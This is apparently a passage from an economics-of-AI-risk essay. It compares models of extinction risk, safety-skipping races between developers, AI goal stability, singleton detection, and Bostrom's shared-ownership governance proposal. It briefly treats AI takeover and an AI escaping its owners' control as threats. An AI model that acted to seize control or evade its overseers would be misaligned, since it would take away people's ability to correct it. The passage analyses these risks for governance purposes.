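Economic models can show that some beliefs are inconsistent even when they can't predict the future. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and that γ is two, can't justify building it now by the promise of wealth alone, because in Jones's second model even infinite wealth justifies a risk of at most 7%. They would also have to expect much longer lives, or give up one of the two numbers. Similarly, someone who thinks the leading developers are closely matched, hostile and well informed about each other can't also expect the winner to take full precautions, unless something outside the race model restrains it.

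Economists can also use the models to decide what to measure. In the race model, the key quantity is how far ahead a developer can get by skipping safety work, which a laboratory could estimate from its own schedules. In Jones's model, AI's effect on death rates matters more than whether growth is 10% or infinite, at least when γ is two or three. Gans's result depends on whether an AI can keep its goals as it becomes more capable, and researchers could begin to test that on existing systems.

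Korinek recommends monitoring research breakthroughs, new AI products, the use of AI across the economy, and financial markets. These indicators could give warning of AGI, but they would be less useful for detecting a singleton. Detecting one early would also require information about who controls computing power and how quickly a country could replace an AI supplier that cut it off.

Carvalho thinks such a cut-off could become a political weapon. In his scenario, governments desperate for growth give special legal treatment to AI companies, which go on to absorb much of the energy and logistics industries. These companies could then punish a country by denying it access to AI. This depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up, and competition policy is one of his main remedies.

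That remedy conflicts with the race model, in which adding competitors usually increases the danger. When µ is two and every team knows the others' capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. A regulator who breaks up the leading company to prevent a singleton might therefore make a disaster more likely. Merging the leading teams might reduce the risk of disaster but make a singleton more likely.

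In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes an arrangement that might ease the conflict. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and investors around the world would own shares in them. The number of teams could stay small while the profits spread widely, and people who owned shares in several competitors would have less reason to care which one won. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that the plan would legitimize a huge windfall for founders and early investors. The plan also depends on institutions that a takeover would destroy, since shares in an AGI company are worth little if nobody can make the company, or its AI, respect the shareholders' rights.
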